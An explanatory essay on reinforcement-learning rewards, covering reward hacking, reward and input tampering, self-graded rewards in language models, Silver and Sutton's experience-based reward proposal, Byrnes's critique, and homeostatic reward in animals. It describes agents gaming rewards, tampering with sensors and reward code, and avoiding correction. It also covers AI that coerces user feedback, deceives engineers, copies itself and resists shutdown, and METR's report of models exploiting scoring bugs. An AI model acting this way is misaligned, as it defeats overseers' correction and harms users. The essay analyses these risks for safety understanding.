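# Rewards from an agent's own observations, and what goes wrong when agents judge their own success

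## What is a reward, and when is it grounded or self-assessed?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. Nobody tells it which action was correct. Engineers have used the method to train game-playing programs, walking robots and, more recently, language models that write code.

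A reward is a number that someone has to supply. This is easy in chess, because the rules determine who won. Most tasks have no such rules, so a designer must write a formula, pay people to score the results, or find some measurement of the world that rises when things go well. The designer can also let the learning program score itself. We don't yet know how far a machine can draw its reward from what it senses after acting, or how its behaviour changes once its own judgement is part of the score. The answers depend on what exactly a reward is.

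### The learning loop

Suppose a robot has an arm and a camera, and its owner wants it to move four dirty dishes from a table into the dishwasher. Researchers call the learner the agent, and the environment is everything the agent interacts with. They divide time into steps. At step t, the environment is in a state, S_t, which includes every fact about it, even a cup hidden behind the cereal box. The agent receives only an observation, here a camera image, which depends on the state but leaves much of it out. It uses that image, and earlier ones if it has a memory, to select an action, A_t, which is a command to the motors. One step later, the environment has changed a little, and the agent receives a new image and a reward, R_{t+1}. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to select actions, and learning means changing that rule.

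What the agent learns to increase is the total reward over time, known as the return. Later rewards usually count for less:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.66 now if it is five steps away, and 0.14 if it is twenty steps away. Suppose the robot gets 1 at the moment the table is clear and 0 at all other times. Without discounting (γ = 1), it gets the same return whether it finishes in ten steps or a thousand, so it has no incentive to learn to finish faster.

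Most agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation. The quantity they try to estimate is

v_π(s) = E_π[G_t | S_t = s],

the expected return from state s for an agent that follows policy π. Reward and value often come apart. A robot that holds the last cup above the dishwasher rack has earned nothing yet, but its situation has a high value. They also differ in what happens when they are wrong. If the value estimate is too high, the expected reward fails to arrive and learning pulls the estimate down. Nothing inside the loop does the same for a wrong reward, because the reward is the standard against which the agent corrects everything else.

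### Where the agent ends

The usual convention places the computation of the reward outside the agent, in the environment, which includes everything the agent cannot change at will. A robot's motors, joints and camera are therefore part of its environment even though they are inside its casing, and so is the circuit that computes its reward. The environment can include things the agent fully understands, and an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still face a hard problem. The convention exists because the reward defines the task, so an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task left.

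In theory we can simply assume this, but in a real machine somebody has to make it true. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that even a board game's score must come from a physical source, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, and that an agent able to act broadly enough could in principle interfere with it.

The table-clearing robot mildly breaks the convention because its reward depends on images from a camera that it can move. It cannot set individual pixels, so on a strict reading the camera is still outside the agent. But the convention is only useful if the agent has to change the table to change its reward. This robot can get an image with no dishes either by carrying them away or by turning to face the wall.

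A language model that grades its own answers has no boundary between itself and the source of its reward, because it generates the grade just as it generates the answer. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) describes this set-up as a decision problem in which every action has two parts, an answer and a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is the reward.

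The boundary may also move during training. Gupta, in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent gains control and understanding of its environment. For example, a robot that at first only bumps into a camera mount could learn to steer it with practice.

### Three jobs under one word

Producing a reward involves three jobs. Somebody must choose what counts as good, such as an empty table with the dishes unbroken. Something must sense what happened, and something must give the verdict by turning the sensor reading into a number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) make a similar division in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. Their "reward process" typically contains a reward function (the rule, usually a computer program, that outputs the number), a mechanism that collects sensory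 data for it, and perhaps a way for the user to update the rule. They also distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number the agent receives. A mistake in any of the three jobs can make the observed reward differ from the intended one.

The common labels for rewards overlap because they describe different parts of how a reward is produced. A reward is hand-written if a person wrote the rule for judging success in code. It is human-judged if people judge each case, or if a model trained on their judgments does so. "Grounded" describes the sensing, and means that the reward comes from the measured consequences of an action rather than from someone's opinion of the action beforehand. A reward is self-assessed if it depends on the agent's own judgment of how well it did.

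The same robot can have any of these. One of the arrangements below uses a success detector, a trained model that takes in sensor data, usually images, and outputs whether a task is complete.

| How the robot gets its reward | Source of the verdict | Grounded? | Self-assessed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scales under the table top measure the load, and a program pays 1 when it reaches zero | Hand-written rule | Yes | No |
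| The owner reads the robot's plan and scores it before the arm moves | A person | No | No |
| The owner comes in afterwards, looks at the table and presses a button | A person | Yes, if she reports what she found | No |
| The robot photographs the table, and a separate, frozen success detector scores the image | A trained model outside the agent | Yes | No |
| The robot photographs the table, and the network in training decides whether it is clear | The agent | Yes | Yes |
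| The robot reports "done" without taking a picture | The agent | No | Yes |

A reward can be both grounded and self-assessed. When a robot photographs the table after its work and judges the photo with its own network, the reward is grounded because the photo shows the actual result. It is also self-assessed because the robot's own network makes the judgement, which training can distort. If a frozen detector judges the photo instead, the case is borderline, because the robot doesn't make the judgement but still chooses where to point the camera. Whether or not this counts as self-assessment, the robot could earn reward by pointing the camera the wrong way.

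No sensor reading determines what counts as good in any of these arrangements. The scales measure weight, but a person decided that zero kilograms is better than five. In an essay reported on by the AI news site The Decoder, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue for rewards that come from an agent's experience instead of from human prejudgement. A useful question about any such proposal is which of the three jobs people would no longer do.

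### How the robot can earn reward for a bad job

Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for every dish that leaves the table. The count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It is a poor one, because the robot can raise it by sweeping dishes onto the floor or by putting dishes back and removing them again. If removing a dish takes two steps, putting one back takes two more, and γ is 0.9, a robot that clears the four dishes and stops earns a return of 2.70. A robot that clears them, then keeps putting a cup back and removing it forever, earns 3.61. The camera works and the program runs as written, so the fault lies in what the designer chose to reward. Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot whose designer notices that good cleaning goes along with heavy use of bleach and rewards the robot for using it. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain.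 Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks the goal well under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimizes hard for the measure.

A second robot has a well-chosen reward, but the program that computes it runs on a computer the robot can reach over the home network. The robot overwrites the program so that every image scores 1. This is tampering with the reward function, which Everitt and colleagues define broadly. The user assumes that certain conditions will hold, under which the program will match the intended reward or come to match it after corrections. An agent tampers when it makes those conditions fail. Suppose the owner fixes errors in the program each evening through the charging dock. A robot that, without changing any code, stays away from the dock to keep a faulty program that gives it high scores is also tampering.

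Tampering with the input corrupts the information that reaches the program without changing the program itself. For example, the robot hangs a cloth over the lens or tapes a photograph of a bare table in front of it. Such tampering is hard to define precisely, because a camera with a photograph in front of it still faithfully shows whatever is in front of it, so its relation to the world as a whole has not changed. Everitt and colleagues therefore look at the relation between the observation and the features that matter for the task, here the dishes on the table. They count a change in that relation as tampering only when it goes beyond the range the designer intended. The definition has to allow some range because a robot cannot work without turning its camera. Whether a slow pan to the empty half of the table counts as tampering therefore depends on the designer's intentions.

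Reward hacking is the general term for getting a high observed reward in a way the designer did not want. Reward tampering is a type of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the reward function or its input. A reward that is a poor proxy for what the designer wants can lead to reward hacking without tampering.

### Where authors draw the lines

Some cases fit more than one of these categories. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any messes and closes its eyes. The robot exploits a poor proxy, since not seeing a mess doesn't mean there is none, but it also tampers with its input. Everitt and colleagues' terms overlap in the same way. Their introduction says that tampering excludes mere "gaming" of a reward function, but their later discussion calls input tampering a specific type of gaming, in which false input causes the function to assign the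 wrong reward. The two statements are consistent if the introduction refers only to agents that exploit a badly chosen function without tampering with the process, for instance by visiting a state to which the function wrongly assigns a high reward.

The older word "wireheading" is even more ambiguous. It comes from experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. Amodei and colleagues treat reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. Africa and Ting also make wireheading a subset of reward hacking, and they tie it to the observation channel, the path by which information reaches the reward. Everitt and colleagues mention the word mainly in connection with the reward function, where an agent alters the program or its output. The word can therefore refer to a problem with the reward function's input, or with the function itself and its output.

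Africa and Ting distinguish reward hacking from wireheading because they think the two need different remedies. They argue that ordinary reward hacking calls for a better specification of the reward, whereas wireheading calls for a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it. That seems right for the clear cases, but other cases are harder to classify. Their own example of reward hacking is a robotic gripper that learned to place itself between a camera and an object so that the object appeared to be in its grasp, which looks like input tampering under the definition from Everitt and colleagues. A better specification can also sometimes help against tampering. If the table-clearing robot gets its reward only when an image shows four dishes in the dishwasher, putting a cloth over the lens would not produce the reward, although showing the camera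 a good photograph of a full dishwasher still would.

People also disagree about whether reward hacking can happen when nobody is training the agent. In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, reported that recent models had exploited bugs in its scoring code or subverted the set-up of its tasks to get impossibly high scores, and it called this reward hacking. Strictly, a score is a reward only if it is used in training, and a model in everyday use receives no rewards. A model might cheat on such a test because it was rewarded for cheating during training, in which case the reward hacking happened then. Or its training may have had no loopholes but produced a general habit of pursuing success by any available means, including cheating. The test score alone does not show which of these happened. Closing loopholes in the training tasks would help only in the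 first case.

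## Can the world supply rewards, as Silver and Sutton propose?

David Silver used to lead reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and played a central part in its Go program, AlphaGo. Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a book chapter released as a preprint in April 2025, Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems have nearly used up what they can learn from human writing and ratings. They expect the next generation of agents to learn mostly from the results of their own actions, with rewards that come from measuring those results.

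### Why human ratings may set a ceiling

Companies commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person rates the model's answer or picks the best of several, and training turns these judgements into a reward. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement, because the person judges the answer before anyone has acted on it. For example, a doctor who rates an AI system's health advice is judging how good it looks before any patient has followed it.

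An agent that learns from human ratings gets better at whatever raters score highly. If it suggests a treatment that works better than doctors believe, it gets a low score and learns not to suggest that treatment again. Silver and Sutton illustrate the problem with the history of physics. An agent that learned from experts a thousand years ago might have explained physical events in theistic terms, and one that learned from them three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each view by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results.

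Their main evidence comes from games and mathematics. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found strategies that changed how people play both games. AlphaProof began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years. It then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs, and in 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

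Each program had an exact test of success, either the rules of the game or the proof checker. Silver and Sutton accept that earlier reinforcement learning never moved from closed problems like these to open-ended ones where the reward seems ill-defined. So the two programs support the claim that a system can surpass human experts when its reward doesn't depend on human opinion, but they don't show that anyone can find such a reward for medical advice or teaching.

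Human ratings also limit an agent less than it first seems, because a rater can recognise good work that he could never have produced. A chess amateur, for example, can follow a winning combination move by move and see that it wins. Ratings therefore limit an agent to what people can recognise, which is more than what they already know. Silver and Sutton at first say only that the agent can't discover strategies that the rater underappreciates, which is the more careful claim. Their later claim that such agents "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge" doesn't follow.

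### When a person's report counts as grounded

Grounded rewards can come from people as well as instruments. Silver and Sutton count a user's report that a cake tasted good, that exercise left her tired or that her headache still hurts, because she is describing what happened after she followed the agent's suggestion. They don't count an expert's prediction, from reading the recipe, that the cake will taste good, because the expert hasn't observed the result. Silver and Sutton add that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though people are part of that experience.

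"Likes", which Silver and Sutton list as grounded signals, are harder to classify. A like is grounded in the sense that it measures a real effect of an answer on its reader, but the reader may not yet have tried the agent's advice.

### The two-level scheme

Silver and Sutton think an agent that pursued a single signal very effectively might become broadly capable, because even a simple goal in a complicated world can require many skills. They defended that idea with two colleagues in the 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. But they accept that an agent with one fixed signal would not do whatever its user asks. They therefore propose using a neural network to combine many signals into one reward, and using the user's feedback to correct the network.

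The chapter describes the scheme in words. In symbols, it could look like this:

R_t = f_φ(e_t, u_t)

Lower level: find the policy π_φ that maximises E[R_1 + γR_2 + γ²R_3 + …]

Upper level: choose φ to maximise E[U], given that the agent follows π_φ

Here e_t is the signals from the environment at step t, and u_t is the interaction between the agent and the user, including the goal she typed. The function f is the neural network, and φ is its adjustable parameters. The lower level is ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward from the current network. At the upper level, U is the user's feedback, such as how satisfied she says she is, and training adjusts φ so that an agent pursuing the network's reward satisfies the user. The two levels would probably alternate, with the network changing a little each time the user comments.

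One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a user who asks the agent to "improve my fitness". The network might then return some function of her heart rate, her sleep and the steps she takes. They give no numbers, so suppose that a sensor in the mattress measures resting heart rate and sleep, that a wristband counts steps, and that the network starts with this rule for each day:

R = 0.5 × (70 − resting heart rate) + 1 × hours of sleep + 1 × thousands of steps

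A gentle plan brings her to a heart rate of 66, 7.5 hours of sleep and 9,000 steps, which earns 18.5. A harsh plan wakes her at five every morning to walk. Her heart rate is again 66, but she sleeps 5.5 hours and takes 15,000 steps, which earns 22.5. The agent learns to prefer the harsh plan. She is soon exhausted and complains, and the upper level changes the network, for example by setting the weight on sleep to 4 and the weight on steps to 0.5. The gentle plan now earns 36.5 and the harsh one 31.5, so the agent switches. One complaint has changed what the agent will do for months. Silver and Sutton hope that a little human data can support a lot of learning without supervision in this way.

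### Is there really no shortage?

Silver and Sutton say that once agents can act widely in the world, there will be "no shortage of grounded signals". They list more than twenty, including cost, profit, sales, exam results, hunger, pain, climate measurements, speed and energy consumption.

The proposed rewards are of very different kinds. Speed and distance are physical quantities, and whether more is better depends on the task. Other rewards already include human judgment, since an error rate counts departures from answers that somebody marked as correct, and an exam result is an examiner's verdict. An agent can't measure hunger and pain directly with an instrument, as it can temperature, so it would have to rely on what people report or on bodily signs.

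Measurements record what happened, not whether it was good. A research agent whose goal is to slow global warming should get more reward when carbon dioxide falls, but a grower who pumps the gas into a greenhouse to feed tomatoes wants the same reading to rise. Multiplying any reward function by −1 gives a new function that uses the same measurements and trains the opposite behaviour, so the measurements alone can't determine which function is right.

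Somebody has to know which direction is better for each signal and also where moving in that direction stops being better. The fitness rule treats a lower heart rate as better and sets no lower limit, so a user whose heart has stopped earns the agent 35 points a day, more than either plan earned under the first weights. The weights also set how much one signal counts relative to another. An hour of sleep was worth 1,000 steps at first and 8,000 after the complaint. Better sensors wouldn't settle that ratio, because it depends on what the user cares about.

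Of the three jobs involved in producing a reward, instruments and users do the sensing in this scheme, the network produces the verdict, and people still choose what counts as good. Users do this through the goals they type and the complaints they make, and designers do it by deciding which signals the network receives and how much one complaint should change it. Silver and Sutton would probably agree, since they never claim to remove human judgement and want it to come after the results and in small amounts. But the scheme then depends heavily on honest, timely feedback.

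### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes works on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers intend, and focuses on reinforcement learning agents. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful future AI will learn mainly from experience, but he thinks their reward scheme would produce an agent that is indifferent to whether people live or die.

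Byrnes begins with the fitness example. If "steps" means whatever the wristband registers, the agent can take the band off the user and attach it to a machine that shakes tins of paint. If this produces 40,000 recorded steps a day while the user's heart rate stays at 70 and her sleep at 7 hours, the agent earns 48 under the corrected weights, against 36.5 for the gentle plan. For this to earn less than the gentle plan, complaints would have to push the weight on steps below about 0.13, and 9,000 real steps would then be worth little more than one point. The agent could also exploit the sleep measurement, which he notes may include sleep under drugs that the agent has forced on the user. Fourteen hours of such sleep would earn 56.

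In other examples from Byrnes, the agent leaves the sensors alone. It could force the user to exercise forever by threatening to kill her, and stop her from switching it off. An agent with five years to teach someone Spanish could make copies of itself to earn or steal money, in case it later needs to pay for tutors or research. It could also bribe whoever runs the exam. Silver and Sutton argued that a simple goal can require many skills, and in Byrnes's examples those skills include getting money and overcoming people who stand in the way.

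He thinks adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't remove the problem, because the agent can force her to give good feedback. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent can increase its reward by forcing or altering people so that they show more happiness and less distress.

How directly the agent gains from forced praise depends on how the design uses feedback. In the formula above, feedback changes the network but isn't part of the agent's reward. An agent that cares only about reward from the present network gains nothing from compliments themselves. It does gain by preventing complaints that would change the network, like the robot that stays away from its charging dock so that its owner can't fix a faulty reward program. An agent that looks ahead to rewards from the changed network can gain by steering the change. Silver and Sutton also suggest in a footnote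 that human feedback could be the agent's whole objective, with the combined signals as a means to it. In that version, the agent gains directly from forced praise, and Byrnes makes the same objection to it.

He then considers the network's freedom to choose among reward functions, picturing a small learning program that picks a coefficient for each of a hundred inputs, such as the user's weight, a company's profits and the number of likes. He calls the set of options a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every combination leads to dangerous behaviour, a clever way of choosing among them doesn't help.

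This argument depends on every option being bad, which Byrnes supports with examples rather than a proof. He also says he may have misread the proposal, and his version of the network does look weaker than the one in the chapter, which takes in the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. A network with that much information might learn to discount steps that a wristband records while the mattress sensor shows the user in bed. So some of the possible reward functions may be good, but the system still has to find them using the user's feedback, which can only cover problems she notices.

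### Why repair might stop working

Engineers already deal with bad rewards by trial and error. They train an agent, watch what it does, and if they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the environment, and try again. Byrnes's example is a boat in a racing game that went round in circles because it scored points that way. Its designers could add rewards for passing checkpoints along the course or remove the objects that gave the points. He expects this method to keep working for some time and to make money.

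He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to anticipate what its engineers will do. An agent that expects them to change its goals might behave well while they are watching and meanwhile gather resources or copy itself to other computers. Silver and Sutton list it as a safety advantage that an agent could learn to work around broken hardware, but an agent with that ability might also work around an off switch.

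Early failures might not give enough warning. Byrnes expects engineers to notice clumsy attempts at deception, train them away by the usual method and conclude that the problem is solved.

A good reward function might not be enough either, because an agent that plans ahead usually judges plans with its value function, a learned estimate of future reward. Training brings the estimate close to the real reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ for a plan unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes compares this with people who refuse an addictive drug that they would enjoy, and with alcoholics who take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward function. The reward that follows a plan normally corrects a wrong estimate, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already escaped or rewritten its reward function.

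Byrnes also doesn't expect such an agent to care about people simply because it understands them. If you see Ahmed queuing for ice cream, you learn what he wants and how to get ice cream, but you will join the queue only if you already want some or want to fit in. Similarly, an agent can recognise distress accurately without wanting to relieve it. Most humans have inborn social drives that make them want to, and Byrnes thinks that language models get much of their considerate behaviour from imitating human text. An agent that learns almost entirely from reward has neither source of concern unless its designers build one in, and he says that nobody yet knows how to do this.

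### How far each side gets

Silver had discussed the danger on DeepMind's podcast, in remarks that Byrnes quotes. He took the well-known example of a system told to make as many paperclips as possible, which ends up covering the world with them. If the system's overall goal were human well-being, Silver said, it would notice that too many paperclips were distressing people and would change the combination of signals it pursued. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. In the chapter, Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that correcting the reward over time gives "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes asked what source code would give an agent the overall goal of supporting human well-being.

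Silver's answer works when people show distress while the harm is still reversible and the agent doesn't control how they show it. Even with a very simple agent, distress can come too late. For example, exercise that wears out a user's knees over ten years may cause little distress in the first nine. Other failures require a much more capable agent, as the table shows for the fitness example.

| What goes wrong | What the agent must be able to do | Does the user's feedback fix it? |
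|---|---|---|
| It makes her walk so much that she loses sleep | Send messages | Yes, once she complains |
| It recommends exercise that slowly damages her knees | Send messages | Only after the damage |
| It gets the wristband onto a paint shaker | Move objects, or talk someone into doing so | Yes, if she finds out |
| It forces her to give good ratings | Threaten or control a person | No |
| It hides its aims until nobody can switch it off | Predict its engineers' reactions and deceive them | No |

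Byrnes shows that the scheme contains nothing to prevent the last two failures. That is a serious gap, because Silver and Sutton propose AI that users can steer "reliably". He hasn't shown that an agent trained this way would want to deceive or coerce anyone. That depends on what training makes the agent care about, and his evidence is mostly an argument about where human kindness comes from. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the opposing view, whose supporters point out that humans and language models can obviously behave in other ways. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) imagines an optimist who has read the reply to Silver and Sutton and still asks for a positive reason to expect a superintelligent AI to be ruthless, a demand Byrnes accepts and tries to meet.

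Byrnes is closer to Silver and Sutton on the usefulness of grounded rewards than his conclusion suggests. A reader of his 2025 essay objected that reward hacking also makes agents less useful. An agent that learns to write papers that only look good isn't doing science, the reader argued, so companies might have to solve reward hacking before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes replied that an agent's owner could hold a reward button and press it only when she was sure the work had succeeded, for example after the money had reached her bank account and she had checked how the agent earned it. He thinks that if agents could learn from such rare rewards, they would be highly profitable until they became able to seize the button.

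The button is a grounded reward, and it works only as well as the owner can judge results afterwards. Byrnes thinks she can judge them when the task is making money, but not when it is alignment research, where experts have disagreed for years and a wrong argument can convince people. His correspondent was more optimistic, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. The disagreement also matters for Silver and Sutton's proposal, since judging an action by its consequences helps only if people can tell what the consequences are.

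Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and Byrnes answered him there. Byrnes's essay also discusses a talk in which Sutton asked why people already feel threatened by AIs that don't exist yet. Byrnes points out that the chapter predicts what future agents will be able to do by reasoning about their algorithms, and that one can reason about their motives the same way. This is a fair answer to the claim that it's too early to worry, though it doesn't establish what the motives will be.

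Sutton's other public statements suggest that he worries less than Byrnes about keeping control. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports a 2023 discussion in which Sutton argued that it may one day be desirable, and even necessary, to grant advanced AI agents autonomy. Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he said at a conference in September 2025 that certain organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it. Neither remark answers the objection about coerced feedback.

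### The programme in late 2026

Silver and Sutton both now run companies devoted to learning from experience. Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, in London. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, reports that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe, at a valuation of $5 billion. Sovereign AI (2026), a British government fund, is also an investor. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that in June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

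In September Kahn named six senior recruits whom the company calls cofounders, four of them from Google DeepMind. One is Junhyuk Oh, who will run reinforcement learning and was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. The company confirmed the appointments and declined to say more. Kahn's article doesn't describe a reward design, and he explains reinforcement learning in the standard way, in which the person who trains the model sets the reward.

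Silver says his company aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning and discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by Sequoia, one of the lead investors, describes a system that learns without pre-training or imitation, from the consequences of its actions "in a world built to teach it". This sounds more radical than the 2025 chapter, whose main example, AlphaProof, started from human proofs. It also brings the company closer to the kind of agent Byrnes worries about, because a system that never imitates people can't pick up considerate behaviour from their writing.

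If "a world built to teach it" means a simulation, the builders can read the world's true state directly, so the agent can't fool them by shaking a wristband. But they have to write the reward themselves, and what the agent learns must still carry over to the real world, where Silver and Sutton said earlier agents trained in simulators had fallen short. Silver and Sutton also suggested that the slowness of real experiments, such as drug trials, might act as a natural brake on AI that improves itself. Simulation could weaken that safety argument because it can run much faster.

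Sutton announced his own company, Oak Lab, in July 2026. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sutton left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found it with his collaborator Khurram Javed. They want to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. Sutton thinks current deep-learning methods are weak and inefficient and need a thorough reworking. A more efficient learner would learn more from each experience, but it would still need a reward.

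*Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) describes a talk in which Sutton illustrated learning from experience with a video of an infant crawling excitedly around a play area and examining toys. Nobody gives the infant a score for each toy, and its interest in them probably comes partly from inborn drives.

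## How do animals turn bodily sensation into reward?

A hungry rat that finds food in a maze will go back to the same spot the next day. Nobody gave it a score, so something in its body must have turned the meal into a reward. Animals are therefore the best existing example of learning from the sensed results of actions, which is what Silver and Sutton want machines to do.

### Reward as a fall in need

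To survive, an animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar, water and salt within narrow limits. Physiologists call this regulation homeostasis. In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that outcomes are rewarding because they reduce a bodily need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combined his idea with reinforcement learning.

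They describe the body's internal state as a list of numbers, H = (h₁, h₂, …), such as glucose level and temperature. Each number has an ideal value, its set point h*. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from its set points:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The exponents n and m control how steeply the drive rises as a deficit grows. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

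r = D(H) − D(H + K)

If n is 4, m is 2 and energy is the only variable, the drive is the square of the deficit. Food that restores 2 units to an animal with a deficit of 10 lowers the drive from 100 to 64, so the animal gets a reward of 36. At a deficit of 4, the same food lowers the drive from 16 to 4, and the reward is 12. An animal already at its set point overshoots by 2 units, which raises the drive from 0 to 4, and the reward is −4.

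Other needs also change the reward. If the animal with an energy deficit of 4 also has a water deficit of 10, the food earns about 1.2 instead of 12, because thirst dominates the total. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments in which hunger inhibits sexual behaviour. The formula also makes an animal cautious. With the energy deficit alone, a guaranteed 2 units of food earns a reward of 12, while a 50% chance of 4 units earns 8 on average.

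Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises its discounted reward on the way to its set point also minimises its discounted deviations from it. When they add up the rewards, the return is

G = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives after each step. The animal can't change D₀, so it can only raise its return by keeping the later drives low. Suppose it starts with a deficit of 10 and γ is 0.9. If it cuts the deficit to 2 and then to 0, it earns 99.6. If it lets the deficit grow to 20 before eating its fill, it earns 60. Without discounting it would earn 100 either way, and would have no reason to avoid nearly starving.

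An animal can't increase its total reward by going hungry in order to enjoy a meal, because it loses more reward by getting hungry than it gains from the later meal. The dish-counting robot, however, could increase its total reward by putting a cup back and removing it again.

Hull's theory couldn't explain why animals act before they need anything. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, researchers gave animals a cue and then injected alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the researchers gave only the cue, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned the same response, because a little early warming prevents a larger drop later.

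The theory covers only rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable, so it doesn't yet explain why an infant crawls towards a new toy. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending it to social rewards and novelty remains a key challenge.

### Taste as a proxy for nutrition

Food relieves hunger only after digestion begins, by which time the animal may have done many other things. Keramati and Gutkin propose that the brain doesn't wait. It uses taste and smell to estimate what the food will do for the body, and computes the reward from that estimate, K̂:

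r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by the true amount, K. Dopamine neurons, brain cells that respond when a reward is better than expected, fire as soon as an animal gets unexpected food. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the same theory to salt. The dopamine response to salt depends on both the taste and the animal's need for sodium.

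Keramati and Gutkin describe a 1969 experiment in which McFarland separated the taste of water from its benefit. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. McFarland then made the green key useless and added a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and stopped once they had drunk enough. The second group never learned to use it, although it would have relieved their thirst. Yet when McFarland divided the water between the two routes in different proportions, the animals stopped after the same total amount. So the animals learned from water in the mouth but were satisfied by the total amount that reached the body.

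Sweeteners test the opposite case, a pleasant taste without the benefit. *Responsiveness and Reliability of a Sipping Device to Measure Motivation* reports that Sheffield, Roby and Campbell showed that a sweet taste with virtually no nutritive value could act as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin explain this by saying that sweetness makes the brain overestimate the benefit. But the sipping-device paper also reports that hungry and well-fed rats pressed a bar at similar rates for saccharin. If saccharin were rewarding only because its taste led the brain to expect less hunger, the hungry rats should have valued it more, as in the example with rewards of 36 and 12.

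For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, that doesn't depend on need. In the squared example, with portions of 2 units and no bonus, another portion is rewarding only while the deficit is above 1. With a bonus of 8, another portion is rewarding until the animal is 1 unit above its set point. In their simulations, agents given this food settled above the set point, even though it was no more nutritious than normal food.

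### How the gut corrects the tongue

The estimate also depends on signals from the gut. *Learning of food preferences* describes an experiment in which Tan and colleagues let mice choose between glucose and the calorie-free sweetener acesulfame K for 48 hours. The mice first drank similar amounts of both, but by the end they strongly preferred glucose. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that when researchers silenced part of the nerve path from gut to brain, mice no longer developed this preference but were still attracted to sweetness. The inborn attraction and the learned preference therefore use different circuits.

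Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022), in *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, traced mice's preference for sugar over sweetener to neuropod cells in the lining of the upper intestine. These cells connect to the vagus nerve, which carries signals to the brain. Of 26 cells that reacted to glucose or to the sweetener sucralose, 14 reacted only to glucose, 4 only to sucralose and 8 to both. The cells used glutamate to signal sugar and another chemical route to signal sweetener. The preference for sugar depended on the glutamate signal.

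Mice can learn the value of sugar without tasting sweetness. In *Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar*, mice that lacked a gene needed for sweet taste received sucrose on one side of a test chamber and sucralose on the other, on alternate days. Two groups later preferred the sucrose side, with scores of 70% and 79%. A third group, which also lacked a certain type of neuron in the hypothalamus, scored 50%, which means no preference.

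These results qualify the older view that food delivered straight to the stomach isn't rewarding. In *Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing*, mice came to prefer flavours paired with glucose infusions into the stomach. Their preference was much weaker for flavours paired with a glucose-like molecule that the gut absorbs but the body can't burn. McFarland's animals may have failed to learn because they received water rather than sugar, or because they had no flavour to associate with the benefit.

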